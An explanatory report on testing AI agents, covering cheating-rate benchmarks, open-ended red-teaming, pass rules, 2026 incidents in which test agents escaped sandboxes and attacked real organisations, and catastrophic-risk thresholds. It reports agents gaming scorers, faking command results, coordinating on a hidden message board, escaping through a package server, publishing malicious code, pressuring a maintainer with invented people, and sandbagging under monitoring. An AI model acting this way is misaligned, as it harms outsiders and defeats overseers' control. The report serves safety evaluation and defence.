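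Realistic tests help show whether guardrails and monitors work. The OpenAI report on GPT-5.5 describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the final reply. Anthropic builds scenarios from its own internal records but does not consider realism enough alone, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company with the research agent could use its million logged actions a day to restore a copy of the environment to the moment before a risky decision, then let the new version of the agent decide. But those logs don't include the kinds of tasks the agent hasn't yet invented.

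Bad behaviour in a test should count for more than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. In their experiments, Claude Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

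Researchers disagree about how much testing can still establish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results apply much beyond the tested settings. But he also sees strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals, which he calls "really good news". Both could be right, since Selsam's warning is mostly about future models.

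Evaluation awareness matters least for guardrails that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. A firewall blocks a forbidden connection whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested, and the red team can attack the firewall without involving the agent.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of how AI agents misbehave. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate across 25 scenarios, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Three more OpenAI models came next, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

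These rates give a company choosing a model for its agent good reason to prefer one near 1% to one above 50%. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is less reliable because the sample has only 25 scenarios, and running each one many times provides little evidence about how a model would behave in others. Even a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios might cheat in up to 11% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence (the exact form of the rule of three).

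The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gave quite different numbers. It ranked Opus 5.5 as least likely to cheat, at 11%, with the next model at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan ranked Opus 5.5 sixth. CheatBench used different tasks and came out in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra. Both tests found that Grok and some Gemini models cheat a great deal, but their rates differ, so the company shouldn't use either test's figures in its own risk estimate.

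The cheating rate in the company's own harness may be higher or lower. One of CheatBench's developers told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, and METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. The company should therefore measure its own agent on its own tasks. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If the research agent had 1,000 chances a day, it would cheat eight times at a rate of 0.8% and 41 times at 4.1%.

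Gray Swan also measures how often hidden instructions take over an agent within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3%, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at 94.3%. If every batch of 15 attacks had the same independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker who ran ten batches would have about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learned from each failure might do better.

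### Tests that evolve with the agent

Because the agent's work keeps changing, Sheth and colleagues propose benchmarks that change with it in task difficulty, environment or scoring. They also want red teams, which ordinarily examine one finished model, to test the whole process as it runs, including the unusual paths its search might take.

Changing the tests makes it harder to tell whether the agent has improved. Suppose the agent passes 97% of the tests in week 11 and 92% in week 12. The agent may have become less safe, or the new tests may be harder. The weekly check can settle this because it also runs the old version on the current tests. If the week 11 version also scores 92%, the drop probably comes from the new tests rather than a change in the agent. A practical test set would keep a fixed, hidden core for comparing versions and add tasks each week that cover the agent's new abilities.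 If the agent writes its first tool that handles passwords, the next set should include ways to misuse that tool.

The best argument for using open-ended search as a safety tool is that people may run out of ideas for new tests before the agent runs out of new behaviour. An ordinary automated attack looks for whatever works best and may return a thousand versions of one trick. An open-ended search also rewards attacks for being different from one another. For the research agent, it could keep a grid with ten ways of hiding an instruction along one side and ten kinds of damage along the other, and save the strongest attack in each of the 100 squares. A language model would then vary the saved attacks to improve them and fill empty squares. If the search finds attacks for 40 squares, the company has 40 different weaknesses to examine, and the other 39 stay on record after it repairs the worst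 one.

Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, and they list testing ordinary models and agents as one of the opportunities for open-ended AI. They reply that safety analysis is still needed even when robustness improves, because the mechanisms that find new solutions can also produce failures that are harder to predict as a system moves beyond what anyone has tested.

The reply is correct, but a company can still benefit from using open-ended search to attack its agent, without believing that open-endedness makes the agent safe. An empty square may mean that the agent resists that attack or that the search wasn't good enough. The number of full squares isn't a failure rate either, because the search is designed to find failures. The attacking system also keeps inventing harmful things, so it needs its own sandbox and spending limits, and the company has to guard its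 collection of working attacks.

If the company trains the agent on the attacks it finds, it should keep some out of training and save them for the next test. Otherwise the agent may learn to resist only those particular attacks, and the test won't show whether it can resist others.

### Setting the rule before the test

Once results are in, the people who want to run the new version can usually find a reason to excuse a bad one. The company should therefore write down in advance what counts as a pass, what counts as a failure, and what leaves the matter open. For the research agent, the rules could be:

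| Claim | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks data in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary tasks | 30,000 different, valid tasks without a leak | Any confirmed leak | Too few valid runs, or different behaviour in obvious and realistic tests |
| The first monitor catches at least 90% of harmful actions | It misses 20 or fewer of 300 planted actions | It misses more than 40 | It misses 21 to 40 |
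| Skilled attackers can't get data out in 200 hours | They fail, after breaking a deliberately weakened copy | They succeed once | They can't break the weakened copy, or are still making progress when time runs out |

Planting 300 harmful actions gives a fairer test than planting 29. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful actions is good enough, but it would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time. With 300 planted actions and 20 allowed misses, it would pass about 90% of the time, while a monitor that misses 10% would pass less than 5% of the time. The weakened copy of the sandbox in the last row tests whether the attackers are capable enough. If they can't break a sandbox with a known hole, their failure to break the real one is little evidence that it is secure.

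The rules should also specify how to score cheating, refusals and broken tasks. If a company had promised extra protections for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below that threshold under METR's usual scoring and far above it under the other methods. Whoever chose the scoring method after the test would therefore have decided whether the protections applied.

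Test results are sometimes inconclusive. METR had no robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for such uncertainty, according to Apollo Research (2026). For the company, that means a version with inconclusive results doesn't run with full access. The company can use an earlier version that passes the current tests, or give the new one less access while the testers find out more.

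The company also needs to limit retesting. A version that leaks on average in exactly one of every 10,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a leak. If the company repeated the test up to ten times and accepted the first clean result, that chance would rise to about 40%. The company should count every run of the same version, including those that leaked, and start a new count only after changing something that could plausibly have caused the leak.

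## Running dangerous tests without harming outsiders

To find out whether the research agent could break into the payroll system, the company has to let it try. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the harness and instructions from its public products could cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. A test with those protections on would be safer, but testers would learn little about what the model could do without them.

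Sealing a test off from the internet can also make a model look weaker than it is, because real attackers use the internet. *Addressing Recent Incidents* makes this argument for controlled access. It is an account by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models in hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations. All the tests ran with some safeguards off. OpenAI's models escaped, Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access.

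### The escape from OpenAI's test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The sandboxes could connect to an internal server that supplied software packages, which could connect to the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and went online through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data.

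*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared a message board on the server, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat, and within four hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to any task. But they believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

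OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to its technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity knocked the server out on 4 July. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early the next day. The leaders who handled the outage had not understood that agents in separate tests were working together. OpenAI stopped the tests after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

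### The connection left open in Irregular's environment

Anthropic's models were taking tests that Irregular had built, and their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment was actually connected to the internet, though neither company knew, so the models didn't have to escape to get online.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. In one incident, the invented target company shared its name with a real website, and Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000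 targets and broke into one company's application. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. Anthropic found it in August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

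### The access that AISI allowed

AISI connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in one run, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

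| | OpenAI | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Unknown flaws in a shared server | A connection left open by mistake | Deliberate permission |
| Time from first intrusion or unsanctioned action to discovery | Nine days | About seven months in the oldest case | Up to three days |
| How the organisation found out | A security alert, then contact with Hugging Face | A review of old transcripts | A security alert |
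| Most direct remedy | Isolate every service the sandbox can reach | Check the connections before each run | Allow only listed destinations |

### What went wrong in all three

Each of these remedies would have missed at least one of the other problems. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would not have stopped them. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed a check for direct internet connections because they had no such connections.

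None of the tests had a monitor that could recognise a forbidden action and stop the run in time. Hard or impossible tasks also contributed to the rule-breaking. The ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's agents wrongly concluded from a faulty prompt that no permitted solution existed, but others broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

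The company can't count on the agent to notice that a target is real and stop. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly reasoned that everything was simulated. It later withdrew that judgment. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own in its original run, which Anthropic first took as a hopeful sign, but it continued the attack in most replays.

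Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Even 30% is far too often for the company to leave a connection open and trust the agent not to misuse it.

### A procedure for the payroll test

The company should start with a sealed copy of the payroll system, filled with invented employees. If the agent breaks into the copy, the company knows enough to strengthen the real system, and internet access would add danger but little further information. If the agent fails, it may have lacked a tool that an attacker could download. The company can put that tool in the sandbox and try again, then allow connections to listed destinations one at a time. It should allow unrestricted internet access only if the result would change a decision and no safer test could provide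 it.

Before each run, the testers should:

1. Check that no invented company name or web address belongs to anyone real. Irregular recommends repeating this check because people keep registering new addresses.
2. Confirm that a permitted solution exists, and let the agent report a broken task without losing points.
3. Ask the agent to try to escape from the sandbox, inside a second sandbox with no internet access. People should watch closely, and the agent should have instructions to stop and report any success.
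4. Block every outside connection except the ones on the list, then test the block from inside.
5. Give each run its own passwords and access keys, which open nothing else and expire when the run ends.
6. Write the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still holds if someone has left a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
7. Save the exact configuration, including the model, the active safeguards, the network rules and the targets.

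Several of these steps come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out practices for outside testers. The escape by OpenAI's agents is a reason for caution with the fourth and fifth steps. An internal software package server is safer than a public site, but those agents used one to get online and exchange messages, using a password shared across many runs. The research agent's package server should therefore have no route to the internet, and each run should have its own read-only copy.

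Live monitoring is harder in a hacking test than in ordinary work because nearly everything the agent does looks suspicious. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to carry out. A list of allowed addresses makes monitoring easier. If the payroll test allows five addresses, the monitor can treat any attempt to contact a sixth as a violation, without judging whether it looks like an attack. This check doesn't work when the test allows the whole internet. A second monitor has to watch what the agent does at the approved addresses, since Claude Cowork leaked files through an address on its own list.

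That second monitor shouldn't rely on what the agent believes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic already knew what to look for, so these monitors may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

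For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is too slow for the research agent, so software should end a dangerous test run at the first forbidden connection. If the alarm turns out to be false, staff only have to repeat the run. Nobody should restart the test until investigators can explain what the agents were doing as well as how they got out. OpenAI's July restart failed because the company had repaired its server without understanding how the agents were cooperating.

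The company should warn outsiders before it understands the whole incident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in, which helped both companies realise they were investigating the same attack. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. For the payroll test, the company could set a 24-hour limit and send whatever it knows by then: which systems the agent reached, when, what it took and which passwords to change.

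### What changed before testing resumed

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal tests found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had let them compromise outside systems. By 31 August both internal and outside tests were running again, and Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow its new practices. Tests that need the internet get a separate review of whether anyone could reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

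OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package server from the research environment and moved that environment's workloads into virtual machines. It also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to such tests. In late August, as some research slowly resumed, OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

AISI stopped the related tests and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It announced detailed network controls for its simulated networks, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It now requires a specific justification for internet access. In August, AISI said some of these measures were still under way and gave no date for restarting the tests.

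### Investigating an incident from outside

A harmful action alone doesn't show why a model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have usually found benign explanations. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the company's first explanation was too generous. Both are reasons for someone with no stake in the answer to investigate again.

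On 28 July METR proposed how outside researchers could investigate the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first covers what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. It also includes whether the models would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. The second covers causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address it.

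Investigators can answer much of the first group of questions by reading transcripts. For the rest, they would need enough access to run the models themselves, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For a deeper inquiry, they might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

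The Hugging Face inquiry was of the narrower kind. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days, according to the opening of their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

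The investigators still reported findings that a company might have preferred to leave out. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the result of a command, although the examples the investigators saw were easy-to-notice trials. The agents tried many ways to hide cheating from the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded the other half of METR's questions, so the investigators did not assess the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm what it said. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

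The investigators took no payment, and they said they had noted any other removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. Greenblatt calls OpenAI's release of the transcripts an excellent precedent. But OpenAI decided whether an inquiry took place and had to agree to its scope. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet.

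METR's agreement with Anthropic is wider. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run. In July it withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Withholding them from the public is reasonable, provided that the investigators can read everything.

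The saved versions and logs the company keeps for tracing faults would also help outside investigators. If the company locks away a dangerous version of the research agent, it should keep a sealed environment where investigators can still run it.

### Several companies, one evaluator

Irregular tests models for several leading AI companies, so a single mistake affected more than one of them. OpenAI's models also reached the internet from Irregular's environment, and one exploited a real website that had the same name as an invented target. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, so OpenAI benefited from its competitor's decision to run a search.

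Irregular and Anthropic differ on how far the problem spread. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. A customer whose tests used a fourth scenario would want to know which account to rely on. The customer may also have to throw out its results, because a model that could search the internet during a supposedly sealed test might have scored higher than it would have without that access.

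A commentary in SC Media suggests three contract terms for this situation. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run's configuration. It would notify every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if someone else's test uncovered the fault. It would also check past runs for the fault when a customer asked, without revealing other customers' data.

Shared systems can also let one company's model affect another's. In one of its two unsanctioned actions during AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left on a public website. An evaluator should give each customer's models a separate environment and clear away anything they leave behind, inside or outside it, before the next run.

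## Evaluating catastrophic risks

If the research agent breaks into the sealed copy of the payroll system, the company learns that the agent can attack one kind of business software. To judge whether the agent could help cause a catastrophe, the company would also need to know whether the same skill works against hospitals or power companies, who could get the agent to use it, and what would stop them.

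### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluator can work towards an answer in six steps:

1. Describe a path to harm, including who acts, what they want and what they attack.
2. List the abilities the path requires, and mark the ones that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.
3. Test whether the AI system supplies those abilities.
4. Test the safeguards that should block the path.
5. Estimate the risk that remains.
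6. Compare it with a threshold that the company set before it saw any results.

AI companies mostly base their thresholds on a model's abilities, which are easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to have certain protections in place. Someone then has to judge whether those protections reduce the risk enough.

A company can easily misjudge the risk of a serious attack. Suppose one attacker in ten could get past its safeguards, and one in ten has the skill to turn the agent's help into a serious attack. Multiplying the two gives one dangerous attacker in 100, but that is correct only if the two traits are unrelated. If the same attackers have both, one in ten is dangerous.

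An open-ended system adds a problem at the third step, because it may gain an ability after the company has approved it. Anthropic told investors that its models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that it may discover these only after a serious incident (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The research agent can also gain abilities after training by writing new tools. For every path it considers blocked, the company should therefore record which ability the agent lacked and test for that ability in each weekly check.

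### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds.

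*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices, conducted in a real laboratory. Of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and staff graded the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

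The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

This result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for a success rate of about 19% in the internet group. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

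The researchers later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the central sequence, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.4. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would finish with the internet alone, about 87 would finish with the models, though anything from 46 to 155 would fit the data. More people succeeded in the group with models on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and that group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

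The chat records help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for a cloning task. Novices may not have known enough to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that make fewer sequence errors, and expect novices to get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the researchers also made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker, by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks. The trial did not cover experts or chemical weapons, so it provides little evidence about Anthropic's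 higher threshold.

An open-ended system could remove one of the novices' obstacles even if its underlying model stayed the same. After the company had approved the research agent, the agent might write a tool that checks DNA sequences, which could prevent the errors that held these novices back. A company that has no interest in biology can keep biological data and software out of the agent's reach. A company that does biology should reassess the agent when it gains a new sequence tool.

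### Cyberattack

OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

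On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and tests (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

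After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a set of tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. All were in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

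The threshold refers to "many" systems, while the announcement describes successful attacks on only two well-protected ones. OpenAI was right not to wait for more successful attacks, since Astra could have done real damage in the meantime.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached the Critical level, because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough (*Safety overview*, 2026). At first, it planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. In tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests designed to draw both models into attacking the security systems around the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

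These are large improvements, but they don't establish how much risk remains. Other safeguards have to catch the 8.5% of jailbreak attempts that Astra did not refuse. The announcement also doesn't give the number of tests behind Astra's zero failure rate, so readers can't calculate how high the true rate might be. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people trying to defend their own systems.

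OpenAI says Astra can hack "with the right tools and access". An agent that builds its own tools could make some of the ones it lacks, so a deployer can't rely only on the developer's assessment of the model. The deployer should test the research agent with every tool the agent has made so far, and ask the developer how close the underlying model came to the next threshold.

### Loss of control

Loss of control can mean anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to AI that people can never switch off. Apollo Research grades such events by how much harm they do (severity) and how hard they are to end (persistence). Its mildest category is deviation, in which the harm is limited and people can recover. In bounded loss of control, the harm is severe and the event is difficult but possible to end. In strict loss of control, people can't regain control.

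The OpenClaw agent that deleted hundreds of emails would count as a deviation, since its user stopped it within minutes. The break-in at Hugging Face did more harm and lasted for days, but it would probably also count as a deviation, because OpenAI could end it by stopping its tests. The scale also separates events that a single measure of harm would group together. An agent that shuts down a power grid for an hour causes severe but brief harm. A copy of an agent running unnoticed on a rented server may harm nobody for months, but people can't easily stop it if its behaviour changes.

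Anthropic's threshold for loss of control applies when AI systems have enough access and autonomy to plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to become possible first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. The possibility is no longer remote, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

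Evaluators need to test what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what its access would let it do. For example, a model that can copy itself is less worrying if it never tries to, and even less worrying if it has nowhere to put the copy.

An open-ended system makes persistence a bigger problem because it can carry a fault into later versions. Suppose the research agent begins hiding some of its actions in week 10 and nobody notices until week 30. The company can no longer trust about 20 of the versions it saved as fallbacks. Programs the agent wrote for other departments may contain the same fault and will keep running after the agent stops. The company should therefore keep a list of every place the agent's programs run and include those places in its stop procedure.

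### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI research is a risk because it could bring all the other dangers closer before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic's policy treats its threshold for this risk as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects the rate of progress to double, and AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

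A doubled rate means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Because these gains multiply, the difference is bigger than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold increase in efficiency, which together have the effect of $3 \times 3 = 9$ times as much computing. A year at double the rate would bring

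$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

times as much. Doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as the computing power available for experiments.

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and efficiency, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to long quotations in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

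METR found that scores on Anthropic's main index of abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

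Staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly in informal polls, and an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

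METR's estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to this over the next 12 months but was not confident that it understood the possible obstacles.

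Outsiders can check only part of this work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the findings harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His second reason is serious because publishing the details could increase the risk that METR was measuring, but it would not justify withholding them from a government or another trusted reviewer.

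In its filing of 2 November, ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching its threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to treat the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which draws on reporting by Gizmodo. The company based this on the progress it expected from future models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that, from her reading of the assessment, Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

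Because the policy used the word "expect", Anthropic could act on its forecast. A rule that required an observed doubling could have led to a long argument about measurement, since METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below 2.

At this threshold, the July 2026 version of the policy commits Anthropic to measures that include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and pursuing ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It does not require the company to stop training. An earlier version did, unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that promise because it thought that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. That may be true, but meeting a threshold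 now commits the company to less than it once did.

Faster research also makes safety assessments go out of date sooner. If research doubles in speed, a deployer that used to reassess its systems once a year would have to do so every six months to see the same amount of progress between assessments. The research agent may also speed up its own improvement. The deployer can watch for this by measuring how much each weekly revision raises the agent's score on a fixed set of tasks. If the gains keep growing, the deployer should allow fewer revisions or test more often.

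### Whether capability tests can support a claim of safety

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set only a lower bound on what a model can do. If so, a company can't prove that its agent is harmless by showing that the agent failed at a hacking test. Anthropic allows tests a larger role. In its policy, it recommends that developers make a strong argument against catastrophic sabotage, and accepts that this argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

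The disagreement matters less when a model is far below the dangerous level. Testers might remove the model's refusals, give it more help than any attacker would have, and still see it fail at a task much easier than the dangerous one. It would then be reasonable to act as though the model can't do the dangerous task, although the test doesn't prove that.

As models improve, it gets harder to argue that a model is safe because it scores low on tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. The finding doesn't indicate that Astra does this on its own, but a low score from such a model is weaker evidence than it would once have been. An open-ended system could also lose a large margin of safety with its next revision.

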